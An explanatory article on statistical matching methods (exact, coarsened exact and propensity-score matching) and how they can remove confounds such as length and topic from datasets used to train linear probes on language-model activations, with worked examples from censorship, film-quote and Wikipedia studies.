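# Matching methods for text data and their use in building probing datasets

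## Background: confounding, matching and probes

Matching is a family of statistical methods for comparing two groups that differ in more ways than the one under study. The analyst picks, pairs or weights units from the two groups (people, schools, documents) until the groups look alike on the measured attributes she wants to hold constant, then compares them. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, defines matching as any method that aims to equate the distribution of these attributes, called covariates, between the groups. Work on matching began in the 1940s and gained a theoretical basis in the 1970s. Social scientists have since adapted it to text to compare documents, or the people who wrote them, while holding the documents' subject matter constant.

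Researchers who study the inside of language models have a similar problem. They train small classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept such as sentiment or toxicity from the numbers a model computes while processing a text. A probe is trained on texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, but the two collections rarely differ in the concept alone. If toxic comments run longer than polite ones, for example, the probe may learn to detect length. Matching the two collections is an obvious remedy, but statisticians developed matching to estimate the effects of treatments, and someone training a probe usually has no treatment and doesn't need an effect estimate. Can matching still produce data from which a probe learns the intended concept?

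### Censored and uncensored users

Censors in China remove some social media posts and leave others up. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) use data from the platform Weibo to study whether users who have a post censored go on to have more posts censored later. An experiment would mean censoring people at random, which the researchers call impractical and unethical outside a laboratory. The alternative is to compare censored users with uncensored ones, but the two groups write about different things.

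The treatment here is censorship, with $T_i = 1$ if user $i$ lost a post and $T_i = 0$ if not. The outcome $Y_i$ is the share of the user's later posts that the censors remove. The potential-outcomes framework, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974, defines two outcomes for each user, $Y_i(1)$ with censorship and $Y_i(0)$ without it. The effect on that user is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe this difference, because each user is either censored or not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

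Averages are more tractable. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of the difference over everyone. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the mean over those who received the treatment:

$$\text{ATT} = E[Y(1) \mid T=1] - E[Y(0) \mid T=1].$$

The researcher can compute the first term, the later removal rate of censored users. The second term is the removal rate the same users would have had if they had not been censored, and she has to estimate it from other users.

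The tempting substitute is the average among uncensored users. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook by the statistician Peng Ding, works out the error that this introduces. In the present notation,

$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = \text{ATT} + \big\{E[Y(0) \mid T=1] - E[Y(0) \mid T=0]\big\}.$$

The term in braces is the selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups even if no one had been censored. An example with invented numbers shows how large this bias can get.

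| Topic | Censored users | Their later removals | Uncensored users | Their later removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 80 | 13% | 20 | 10% |
| Football | 20 | 3% | 80 | 2% |

Censored users lose 11.0% of their later posts on average and uncensored users 3.6%, a difference of 7.4 percentage points. The difference is 3 points among users who write about politics and 1 point among those who write about football. Most of the 7.4 points arises because users who write about politics are more likely to be censored in the first place and also lose more of their later posts. Topic is a confounder, a variable that influences both treatment and outcome and so distorts the plain comparison. Confounding can even reverse the sign of a difference. In a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments from Ding's textbook, one treatment succeeded more often with small stones (93% against 87%) and with large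 stones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%), because three quarters of the patients who received it had large stones.

To match on topic, the researcher pairs each censored political writer with an uncensored one, and does the same for football. She has only 20 uncensored political writers for 80 censored ones, so she uses some of them more than once. Averaging the differences within pairs gives $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$ points, an estimate of the ATT. The ATE would weight the two topics equally, because each makes up half of the whole sample, and would come to 2.0.

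Before matching, politics accounted for 80% of one group and 20% of the other. After matching, the groups are balanced on topic, meaning that this covariate has the same distribution in both, or $P(X \mid T=1) = P(X \mid T=0)$. Random assignment would have balanced every attribute, recorded or not, apart from chance differences. Matching can be expected to balance only the attributes the researcher measured and any others that happen to correlate with them.

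### Three assumptions

The 2.6 points equal the true effect only if, within each topic, the uncensored users are comparable to the censored ones. Researchers divide this requirement into three conditions.

Conditional ignorability requires that, among units with the same covariates, treatment carry no information about the potential outcomes:

$$T_i \perp \big(Y_i(0), Y_i(1)\big) \mid X_i.$$

Epidemiologists call this assumption unconfoundedness, and social scientists call it selection on observables. It would fail here if the censors kept a private list of troublemakers and targeted them first. No dataset can show whether the assumption holds, because it concerns unobserved outcomes, so researchers have to argue for it from knowledge of how the treatment was assigned. Stuart thinks the assumption is often more reasonable than it sounds, because matching on recorded covariates also controls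 for unrecorded ones to the extent that the two are correlated. Here, a user's past removals would probably reflect whether they were on the censors' list. Estimating the ATT requires only the weaker condition that $E[Y(0) \mid T=1, X] = E[Y(0) \mid T=0, X]$.

The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) is what entitles anyone to write $Y_i(1)$ at all. In symbols,

$$Y_i(T_1, \dots, T_n) = Y_i(T_i),$$

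so a user's outcome depends on that user's own treatment and on nobody else's. Censors who began watching the friends of everyone they censored would violate it. Rubin's version also requires that the treatment come in a single form, at least as far as the outcome is concerned. Ding's example of trouble is body mass index. Diet, exercise and surgery all lower it and may affect life span quite differently, so "the effect of lowering BMI" names no one quantity.

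Positivity, or overlap, requires every kind of unit to have some chance of landing in either group:

$$0 < P(T_i = 1 \mid X_i = x) < 1 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

If censors removed every post about protests, there would be no uncensored protest writers to compare with the censored ones, and no matching algorithm could fix this. Stuart gives the example of a group of adolescents in which every heavy drug user also drinks heavily, so researchers cannot use the data to separate the effect of drugs from the effect of alcohol. Overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the covariates record more detail, which is a serious problem when the covariates are the words of a document.

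### Text as treatment, outcome and confounder

Text can be the treatment, the outcome or a confounder in a causal study. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate these roles with an imaginary online forum that wants to reduce harassment. Text is the treatment in a study of whether second-person pronouns make readers more likely to report a post. It is the outcome in a study of whether suspending users for a week makes their later posts less toxic than suspending them for a day. It is a confounder in a study of whether displaying a female icon draws harassment, because users with that icon may write about different subjects from other users, and some subjects attract more abuse whoever writes about them.

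Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, distinguish two ways that text can serve as a confounder. Sometimes the text itself is the confounder, as in the censorship case, where the content of a post affects both whether it is censored and what its writer does next. In other studies, the text is a proxy for a confounder that was not recorded. For example, a researcher estimating the effect of smoking on life expectancy may want to adjust for occupation but have no employment records, and so infer occupation from people's social media posts.

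Researchers began matching on text to adjust for confounding. Of the 13 applications that Keith and colleagues tabulate, nine use some form of matching, and most of those match on social media users' earlier posts. These posts must predate the treatment. In a study of censorship, for example, posts that a user wrote after being censored may already reflect the censorship, so matching on them would hold constant part of the effect that the researcher wants to estimate.

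### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). To get a single vector for a whole text, researchers usually take the last token's activation or average the activations of all the tokens.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual setup. A model $f$, which the researcher leaves unchanged, turns a text $x$ into the activation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. A probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a prediction of some property $z$. The researcher trains and tests the probe on a probing dataset, a collection of texts with labels for $z$. Early probes, from around 2015, predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Many current probes have a safety purpose. For example, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant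 Behaviours in Large Language Models*, train probes to detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. Good performance means that the activations contain information that predicts the labels of that particular dataset, but it does not show that the model itself uses the information. Belinkov discusses this limitation at length.

Most of these probes are linear. They score an activation $h$ by a weighted sum of its entries, $w^\top h$, so each probe is defined by a direction $w$ in activation space. There are two common ways to find $w$.

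Logistic regression models the probability that a text has the concept as $1/(1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)})$. It chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means involves no optimisation. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

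$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

To turn scores into yes-or-no answers, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sets the threshold midway between the two projected means. Many studies use no threshold and instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

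The two directions can differ considerably. Logistic regression uses every training example and may find any direction that separates the classes, whereas the difference of means depends only on the two class centroids, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the logistic regression direction as a filter, from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means as a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The second description holds only if the competing concept varies independently of the target in the data used to compute the means. Bajwa and Poesio note that with paired examples, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share, which leaves their differences in the result.

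### How a toxicity probe learns length

Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is 0.5 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one, and the second is 1 for a long comment and 0 for a short one. A researcher collects 100 toxic comments, 80 of them long, and 100 harmless comments, 20 of them long. The class means are $(0.5, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0.2)$, so the difference-of-means probe is $w = (0.5, 0.6)$. Long toxic comments score 0.85, long harmless ones 0.60, short toxic ones 0.25 and short harmless ones 0. With the threshold at the midpoint, 0.425, the probe flags every long comment and no short ones. It is right 80% of the time, the same as classifying by length alone, and its accuracy will be the same on held-out comments from the same source.

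If half of each class were long, the means would be $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, and the probe would be $(0.5, 0)$, which gives length no weight. The arithmetic is the same as in the censorship table, with activations in place of removal rates. Logistic regression does better on noise-free numbers like these, because the toxicity entry alone separates the classes. If that entry is noisy, or if large weights are penalized, length again helps lower the loss and so receives some weight.

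Feder and colleagues describe the same mechanism in a classifier that predicts diagnoses from medical records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the illness is and in how their staff write, so writing style predicts diagnosis in the training data. The classifier learns to rely on features like formatting markers, and its accuracy falls on records from new hospitals.

A more accurate probe could still have this problem. Length is a nuisance here, which *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) defines as an attribute distinct from the target concept that may be correlated with it. Let $T$ now be 1 when the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, and define $N$ the same way for the nuisance. Compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Under $s_2$, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative at most $\alpha$,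 so both scores have an AUROC of 1, but only $s_2$ changes when the nuisance changes and the target does not. Raising the toxicity entry of the invented model from 0.5 to 1 gives $s_2$ with $\alpha = 0.6$, so the probe ranks every comment correctly but still adds 0.6 for length.

Real probing data have this defect too. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, specious claims about methodology are systematically shorter than plausible ones, and a probe given only length reaches an AUROC of 0.81 within domains. The full probe averages 0.92 when transferred to a new domain and 0.79 after the direction that tracks length is removed, so most of the signal survives. It is harder to tell how much of the drop was due to length, because a direction that tracks length in such data may also carry some of the concept.

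Researchers would rather break the correlation before training, which is when matching is applied. Stuart separates the design of a study, which uses background information on the units, from the analysis of outcomes, and places matching in the design. She also mentions its use for noncausal questions, such as the study of racial disparities. The same algorithms can therefore be run with toxicity as the treatment and length and topic as the covariates. It is less clear what the result guarantees, because the three assumptions concern potential outcomes, and it is not obvious what the same comment would be without its toxicity. Success is also judged differently, since an ATT estimate has to be close to the true effect for the treated units under study, while a probe has to score new texts correctly, including the kinds that the matching discarded.

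## Exact and coarsened exact matching

Exact matching compares units only with units that have identical values on every chosen covariate. The censorship example used it with topic as the only covariate. In the one-to-one version, the researcher finds for each treated unit $i$ an untreated unit $j$, called a control, with $X_j = X_i$, and takes $Y_j$ as her estimate of $Y_i(0)$. She can also use every control with the same values, which wastes less data. The units then fall into cells, one for each combination of covariate values, and her estimate is

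$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \sum_s \frac{n_T^s}{n_T}\left(\bar{Y}_T^s - \bar{Y}_C^s\right),$$

where $n_T^s$ is the number of treated units in cell $s$, $n_T$ is the number in all cells, and the two bars are the average outcomes of the treated units and the controls in that cell.

Exact matching balances combinations of covariates as well as each covariate separately. Suppose that half of the toxic comments and half of the harmless ones are long, and that half of each group are about politics. The two groups could still share no combination of these attributes, if every toxic comment were either long and political or short and unpolitical, and every harmless one were either long and unpolitical or short and political. Matching on both attributes would reveal this, because no toxic comment would have a match. Iacus, King and Porro (2012) show in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking* that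 when every treated unit has an exact match, the measured covariates contribute no error, whatever their influence on the outcome. The analyst can then simply subtract one group's mean outcome from the other's.

### Holding metadata fixed

Exact matches are easiest to find on metadata, such as who wrote a text and where it appeared. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *You had me at hello*, used metadata to study whether wording makes a film quote memorable. Famous lines often come from compelling scenes, so simply comparing them with other lines would mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the scene. The researchers collected the scripts of about 1,000 films and picked out the single sentences that IMDb users had listed as memorable. They matched each one with an unlisted sentence of the same length in words, spoken by the same character in the same film. If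 several sentences qualified, they chose the one closest to the memorable line in the script.

Each of these conditions removes an alternative explanation. Short lines are probably easier to remember than long ones, and memorable lines cluster near the beginnings and especially the ends of films. The two lines in a pair match exactly on film, speaker and word count, but only approximately on position, since no two lines occupy the same place. They were typically just five lines apart, counting only that character's lines.

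The procedure gave about 2,200 pairs. Six volunteers who had not seen the films picked the line listed as memorable 78% of the time on average. In about 60% of pairs, the memorable line had less common words, according to a language model trained on news text, though its grammar was no more unusual. Memorable lines also depended less on context, with fewer third-person pronouns in 64% of pairs and more indefinite articles in 57%. These differences are modest, since chance would give 50%, and they may not be due to phrasing alone. For example, one pair matches "Half a million dollars will always be missed" with "I know the type, trust me on this", which have the same speaker, film and length but are about different things.

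Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, came closer to holding content fixed. They paired tweets in which one author linked to the same web page in different words, and compared how many retweets each version attracted. Matching on author and link holds the audience and subject roughly constant. People could pick the more successful version more often than chance, though far from perfectly. A classifier trained on such pairs beat both the average person and a strong method trained on tweets without these controls. This is encouraging for training probes on matched data, although the two methods may have differed in more than their training data.

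Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, applied the idea to Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They paired each conversation that began politely and ended in a personal attack with one from the same talk page that stayed civil. Without this pairing, a classifier could have predicted attacks from the subject, because editors fight more over some subjects than others. Within pairs, the conversations that later turned hostile tended to open with more direct questions and more sentences beginning with "you", while those that stayed civil tended to open with more thanks and greetings.

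In all three text studies, the researchers grouped texts by outcome and then looked for differences in wording. The censorship study instead started with a treatment and measured its later effect. Building a probing dataset is more like the three text studies, because the researcher sorts texts by label, matches them, and uses a probe to find whatever difference remains.

Matching on author also controls for many unmeasured traits, since two comments by the same person tend to share a dialect, interests and punctuation habits. However, only authors who have written both kinds of comment can be included.

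### Too many cells

Exact matching becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cells. If 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments fell into these cells at random, about 62% of the toxic comments would share a cell with at least one harmless comment. With twenty attributes there are 1,048,576 cells, and the share drops to about 0.1%, or one toxic comment. Text has thousands of such attributes when each word is recorded as present or absent.

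In real data, attributes are correlated, so comments fall into fewer cells than this calculation suggests and matches are easier to find. Long comments, for example, tend to have more paragraphs and more links. Iacus and colleagues report that they usually find a reasonable number of matches in practice. But Liu, Dieng and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Almost Matching Exactly for Causal Inference*, observe that few units have an "identical twin" when there are many covariates.

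One way out is to match exactly on fewer covariates. FLAME, an algorithm that Wang, Morucci and colleagues (2017) describe in *FLAME*, begins with exact matches on everything. It then drops the covariate that matters least for predicting the outcome in a separate set of data, matches again, and repeats. Because it removes covariates in a single order for all units, it misses some good matches. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the covariates separately for each treated unit $t$. In their simplest version, each covariate $j$ has a fixed importance $w_j$, and the algorithm solves

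$$\max_{\theta \in \{0,1\}^p} \theta^\top w \quad \text{such that} \quad x_\ell \circ \theta = x_t \circ \theta \ \text{ for some control } \ell.$$

Here $\theta$ has a 1 for each of the $p$ covariates to keep and a 0 for each one to drop, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, which sets the dropped covariates to zero. The algorithm finds the most important set of covariates on which $t$ has at least one exact match.

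Both algorithms prevent irrelevant covariates from breaking up good matches, but they need an outcome to predict in order to learn which covariates are irrelevant. A probing dataset doesn't include one, so the researcher would have to set the weights by judgement or estimate how strongly each covariate affects the activations.

### Coarsened exact matching

Coarsened exact matching (CEM) keeps every covariate but records each one in less detail. For example, a comment of 143 words needs another long comment as its partner, rather than one of exactly 143 words. King says in *Matching without Balance Checking* that the statistician William Cochran studied a version of CEM about forty years earlier, and that others had used it for decades before that. The procedure has four steps.

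1. Cut each covariate into bins. Word count might become "short" and "long", and years of schooling might become primary, secondary and higher education.
2. Sort the units into cells, so that all units in a cell fall into the same bin on every covariate.
3. Drop every cell that contains only treated units or only controls.
4. Go back to the original, uncoarsened values of the remaining units, and either weight the units or pair them within cells.

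For step 4, Iacus and colleagues give each treated unit that survives a weight of 1 and each dropped unit a weight of 0. A control in cell $s$ receives

$$w_i = \frac{m_C}{m_T} \cdot \frac{m_T^s}{m_C^s},$$

where $m_T$ and $m_C$ are the numbers of treated units and controls that remain in all cells, and $m_T^s$ and $m_C^s$ are the numbers in cell $s$. The second fraction does the work. Controls count for more in cells where they are scarce relative to the treated units, and for less where they are plentiful. The weights of the controls in a cell add up to $m_C m_T^s / m_T$, so each cell has the same share of the control weight as it has of the treated units. The first fraction only keeps the total weight of the controls equal to their number.

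Toxicity can take the place of treatment. For example, a researcher might have 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments and want to match them on length and topic, each divided into two bins. A topic label like "political" is already a coarsening because it reduces everything a comment is about to one category.

| Cell | Toxic | Harmless | Pairs | Weight of each harmless comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
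| Short, political | 300 | 200 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Short, other | 100 | 500 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Long, political | 500 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Long, other | 100 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 | |

Before matching, 60% of the toxic comments are long, compared with 30% of the harmless ones, and 80% are political, compared with 25%. Suppose the activations have one entry that is 1 for long comments and 0 for short ones, and another that is 1 for political comments and 0 for the rest. A difference-of-means probe would have a weight of 0.3 on length and 0.55 on politics.

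Within each cell, pairing keeps all the comments from the smaller class and an equal number from the larger class, discarding the surplus at random. This leaves 450 pairs. In both classes, 33% of the comments are long and 56% are political, so the probe's weights on length and politics fall to zero. Pairing removes 1,100 of the 2,000 comments, including 450 of the 500 long political toxic comments, which were the most common kind of toxic comment in the data.

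Weighting discards nothing, because every cell contains both classes. The researcher uses the weights to average the activations of the harmless comments or, for logistic regression, multiplies each comment's cross-entropy term by its weight. Length and politics again cancel out in the difference of means. But each of the 50 long political harmless comments now counts ten times, so together they carry half of the harmless class's total weight. If a dozen of them come from one thread about a local election, that thread will strongly influence the probe. The effective sample size, by the standard formula $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is 181, so a weighted average over the 1,000 harmless comments is only about as stable as a plain average over 181.

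The two procedures also produce different mixtures of topics and lengths. The weights make the harmless comments resemble the toxic ones, which suits an ATT estimate because it measures the effect on the treated units. For a probe, the toxic comments' mixture is not obviously better than any other, and the researcher could equally well weight the toxic comments to resemble the harmless ones.

CEM's running time grows in proportion to the number of units, and an ordinary database query can sort the units into cells. CEM also works with more than two classes, such as positive, neutral and negative reviews, if the researcher keeps only the cells that contain every class.

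### Choosing the bins

Narrower bins produce closer matches but fewer of them. Iacus and colleagues recommend choosing cutpoints based on knowledge of each covariate, and they demonstrate the approach on a well-known dataset about an American job-training programme. The data cover 297 trainees and 2,490 people from a national survey. The survey group was on average ten years older than the trainees and had earned about \$15,900 more in 1974.

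The researchers divided education by stage of schooling and age into the classes that labour statisticians use. They put people with no earnings in a separate bin and divided the rest into quartiles. CEM matched 176 trainees with 218 people from the survey. The age gap between the two groups fell from 10.2 years to 0.4, the education gap from 1.7 years to 0.1, and the gap in 1974 earnings to about \$1,160.

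The remaining 121 trainees had no one comparable in the survey. To include them in an estimate, the researchers had to extrapolate from a statistical model. Three ways of doing so gave estimates of −\$555, −\$1,323 and −\$3,778 for the programme's effect on annual earnings across all the trainees. Step 3 drops one-sided cells because, as this spread shows, the answer depends on the model when the data contain no comparison.

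Bins can keep units on opposite sides of a meaningful boundary from matching. The main alternative for a numerical covariate is a caliper, the largest distance allowed between two matched units. A caliper of a few years of education could pair a college dropout with a first-year graduate student, whereas a bin edge at graduation keeps them apart. But when the edge is arbitrary, bins can separate similar units and match less similar ones. If "long" starts at 100 words, comments of 99 and 101 words cannot match, but comments of 101 and 400 words can. For such cases, Iacus and colleagues run CEM several times with all the cutpoints shifted by different amounts and keep the version that retains the most units. They find that three shifts are enough and that the gain is small.

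Software can also set the number of bins. One common default, Sturges' rule, uses $\log_2 n + 1$ bins for $n$ units, rounded up, which gives 10 bins for 300 units and 12 for the 2,000 comments above. Rules like this use only the sample and don't account for which differences matter. Widening the bins of one covariate at a time and counting how many matches are recovered is more informative. In the job-training data, 30 such trials took seven seconds and showed that age was the hardest covariate to match, followed by education.

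Wang and colleagues point out that the only way to coarsen an attribute with two values is to drop it. For example, a comment either contains a link or doesn't, so the researcher must match on that exactly or leave it out. CEM therefore helps far more with length than with a long list of formatting features.

### What the analyst can promise in advance

With most matching methods, the analyst fixes the number of matches in advance and checks their quality afterwards. Improving balance on one covariate may worsen it on another, so she may have to adjust and match again. With coarsened exact matching (CEM), she limits the imbalance in advance and finds out afterwards how many units remain. Two units in the same cell cannot differ on a covariate by more than the width of its bin, and narrowing the bins for length does not loosen the limit on any other covariate. Iacus, King and Porro introduced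 the class of methods with this property in *Multivariate Matching Methods That Are Monotonic Imbalance Bounding*, and CEM is its simplest member.

The bins also limit the error in the final estimate. Let $\varepsilon_j$ be the width of the widest bin for covariate $j$, and suppose that a unit's untreated outcome changes by at most $L_j$ when covariate $j$ changes by one unit. Two matched units then differ in their untreated outcomes by at most

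$$\sum_j L_j \varepsilon_j,$$

and the error of the estimated effect on the matched units cannot exceed this either. (Iacus and colleagues give the largest single term $L_j \varepsilon_j$ as the limit, but that is too optimistic. If the outcome is the sum of two covariates, an error in one adds to an error in the other.) The same reasoning applies to a difference-of-means probe. If an activation entry tracks only length and rises by at most $L$ per word, and no length bin is wider than 50 words, then the probe's weight on that entry cannot exceed $50L$.

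Coarsened exact matching (CEM) also tolerates some measurement error, which matters for text because covariates such as topic or formality are often the output of another classifier and contain mistakes. An error changes the matches only if it moves a unit into a different bin. When Iacus and colleagues added random errors to the earnings figures in the experimental part of the job-training data and matched again, CEM kept 95% of the same treated units and 98% of the same controls. Three other methods kept between 70% and 81% of their controls.

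### Differences inside a bin

A limit on imbalance is not the same as balance. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, objects that researchers often treat CEM as if it were exact matching, when it is exact only on the binned values. Write $C$ for the bins and $X$ for the original covariates. Within a cell $c$, the two groups differ on average by

$$\delta_c = E[X \mid T=1, C=c] - E[X \mid T=0, C=c].$$

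If toxic comments are generally longer than harmless ones, they will usually also be longer among the long comments, so $\delta_c$ is not zero. More data will not remove this difference, because the sample difference converges to $\delta_c$ as the sample grows. In Wan's simulations with five covariates, the imbalance after CEM did not shrink towards zero as the sample grew from 2,500 to 12,500 units.

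To see the size of the problem, suppose that comment lengths are uniformly distributed from 0 to 200 words, and that the probability that a comment is toxic rises linearly from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. The researcher divides length into equal bins and weights the harmless comments as above. The table gives the remaining difference in average length between toxic and harmless comments in a very large sample, and the AUROC of a "probe" that uses only word count.

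| Length bins | Remaining difference in mean length | AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no matching) | 66.7 words | 0.83 |
| 2 | 22.2 words | 0.64 |
| 4 | 7.0 words | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.4 words | 0.51 |

With two length bins, the toxic and harmless classes contain the same share of long comments, but word count still separates them clearly better than chance. Checking only the share of long comments would miss this remaining signal, which a probe with access to length can learn to use. Ten bins remove almost all of it.

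Finer bins discard few units when there is one covariate and a large sample, but the number of cells multiplies with each added covariate. Wan also ran simulations with 5,000 units and seven covariates. Sturges' rule gives 14 bins per covariate for a sample of that size, or about 105 million cells, and CEM lost so much data that its estimates became erratic. With three bins per covariate, there were only 2,187 cells and CEM kept many more units, but the units within each cell differed more.

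Iacus and colleagues go back to the original values in step 4 so that the analyst can adjust for those remaining differences, usually with a regression on the exact covariates. Wan objects that the regression must then have the right form, which is the kind of assumption that matching should make less important. CEM's main rival, propensity-score matching, pairs units by their estimated probability of treatment. With three bins per covariate, CEM did slightly better than propensity-score matching when the regression had the right form, and worse when it did not.

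Simulations on the two sides rank the methods differently, and their set-ups explain much of the difference. Iacus and colleagues simulated a treatment worth \$1,000 to everyone. CEM was off by less than \$1 on average and propensity-score matching by \$260, but they estimated the propensity scores with a model of the wrong form, while Wan used a correct one. Their simulation also favored CEM because the effect was the same for everyone, so discarding an average of 65 of the 151 treated units could not bias CEM's result.

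The researcher can reduce the differences within bins without adding cells. She can pair each toxic comment with the harmless comment in its cell that is closest in word count, following Iacus and colleagues' recommendation to run a second matching method inside the cells. This works well where the cell holds many candidates and poorly in a cell like the long political one, with 50 harmless comments for 500 toxic ones. She can also regress each activation entry on the toxicity label and the exact word count, and use the label's coefficients as the probe's direction instead of the difference of means. This removes the remaining influence of length from an entry that rises steadily with length. However, a straight line fits badly if the entry rises steeply up to 50 words and then levels off, so some of the influence stays in the probe.

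## Propensity-score matching and the problem of unlike pairs

Coarsening reduces the number of cells, but the number still multiplies with every covariate. Propensity-score matching avoids cells by replacing all the covariates with one number. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, define the propensity score as the probability that a unit is treated, given its covariates:

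$$e(x) = P(T = 1 \mid X = x).$$

In the first censorship example, 80 of the 100 users who wrote about politics were censored, so their score is 0.8, and the score of the football writers is 0.2. Each topic has its own score, so matching on the score is the same as matching on topic. With more covariates, matching on the score is easier than matching on every covariate, because users who differ in topic, post length and posting rate can still have the same score. A researcher who can't find an uncensored user with the same covariates as a censored one may easily find an uncensored user who was equally likely to be censored.

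### The balancing theorem

Rosenbaum and Rubin's balancing theorem says that among units with the same score, the covariates are independent of treatment:

$$T \perp X \mid e(X).$$

The proof is short. The score is a function of the covariates, so anyone who knows $X$ also knows $e(X)$, and

$$P(T=1 \mid X, e(X)) = P(T=1 \mid X) = e(X).$$

Someone who knows only the score has to average over all the covariate values that share it:

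$$P(T=1 \mid e(X)) = E\big[P(T=1 \mid X) \mid e(X)\big] = E\big[e(X) \mid e(X)\big] = e(X).$$

The probability of treatment given both $X$ and $e(X)$ equals the probability given $e(X)$ alone, so once the score is known, the covariates carry no further information about treatment. If treatment is ignorable given $X$, the same averaging argument holds when we also condition on the potential outcomes, so treatment is also ignorable given $e(X)$. Matching on the score therefore removes all the confounding that matching on the covariates would remove.

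Propensity-score matching balances covariates between groups, both individually and in combination, but two units with the same score need not resemble each other at all. In an example from Roberts and colleagues, a post about a protest might be matched to a pornographic one because the censors are equally likely to remove either.

An invented example shows what happens to the estimate. Suppose that 100 users post about protests, 50 post pornography, and censors target 60% of each group, so all 150 users have a score of 0.6. Protest writers make up 60 of the 90 censored users and 40 of the 60 uncensored ones, which is two thirds of both groups, as the theorem requires. Suppose also that without censorship, protest writers would lose 12% of their later posts and pornography posters 6%, and that censorship adds 3 percentage points for everyone. If the researcher pairs users at random within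 this score, she gets the following mixture.

| Censored user | Uncensored user | Share of pairs | Difference in later removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either subject | Same subject | 5/9 | 3 points |
| Protest | Pornography | 2/9 | 9 points |
| Pornography | Protest | 2/9 | −3 points |

Nearly half the pairs are badly mismatched, and their differences are 6 points too high or too low. These errors cancel, so the average over all pairs is exactly 3.

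### From a text classifier to matched documents

Nobody knows the true score in an observational study, so the researcher estimates it. With text, she represents each document by numbers such as word counts $w_1, \dots, w_p$ and fits a classifier that predicts treatment from them, usually a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{e}{1-e} = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j w_j.$$

She adds a penalty on large coefficients, known as regularisation. When there are more words than documents, an unpenalised regression can usually separate the two groups perfectly, even if the words have nothing to do with treatment, and this pushes every score to 0 or 1. Scoring documents that the classifier has not seen also helps. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, split their data in half, train the classifier on one half and estimate the effect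 on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

Many researchers match on the logit of the propensity score, which is the log of the odds, instead of on the score itself. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 are almost the same on either scale. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are just as close as probabilities, but they correspond to odds of 49 to 1 and 99 to 1, so their logits are much further apart.

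Wan then sets a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the logit, a common choice, and discards any treated document that has no control within it. If that standard deviation is 1.5, the caliper is 0.3 on the logit scale, and a document with a score of 0.50 can match one with a score of up to 0.57. The theorem applies to equal scores, so a wide caliper allows some imbalance.

There are several ways to use the scores. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each treated unit with the control whose score is closest, often without reusing controls. Full matching divides the units into small sets, each with one treated unit and one or more controls, or one control and one or more treated units, so that distances within sets are as small as possible overall. Stratification divides the range of scores into a few intervals and compares the two groups within each interval. Inverse-probability weighting keeps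 every unit and weights it by one over the probability of the treatment it received, so units whose treatment was less likely count for more.

For an ATT estimate, the weights are 1 for treated units and $e/(1-e)$ for controls, where $e$ is the propensity score. Coarsened exact matching (CEM) uses the same weights, up to a constant, with $e$ equal to the share of treated units in the cell. For example, if 300 of the 500 short political comments are toxic, $e$ is 0.6 and each harmless comment gets a weight of $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ under both methods.

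Stratification has been the most common matching method for social media text. Keith and colleagues tabulate 13 applications, five of which stratify on a propensity score, mostly estimated from word counts. In one of the five, Kiciman and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of drinking on more than 63,000 college students who used Twitter. They had no demographic data, so they matched students on their earlier posts. Students who mentioned alcohol went on to write less about studying, express fewer positive emotions and mention more risky behaviour.

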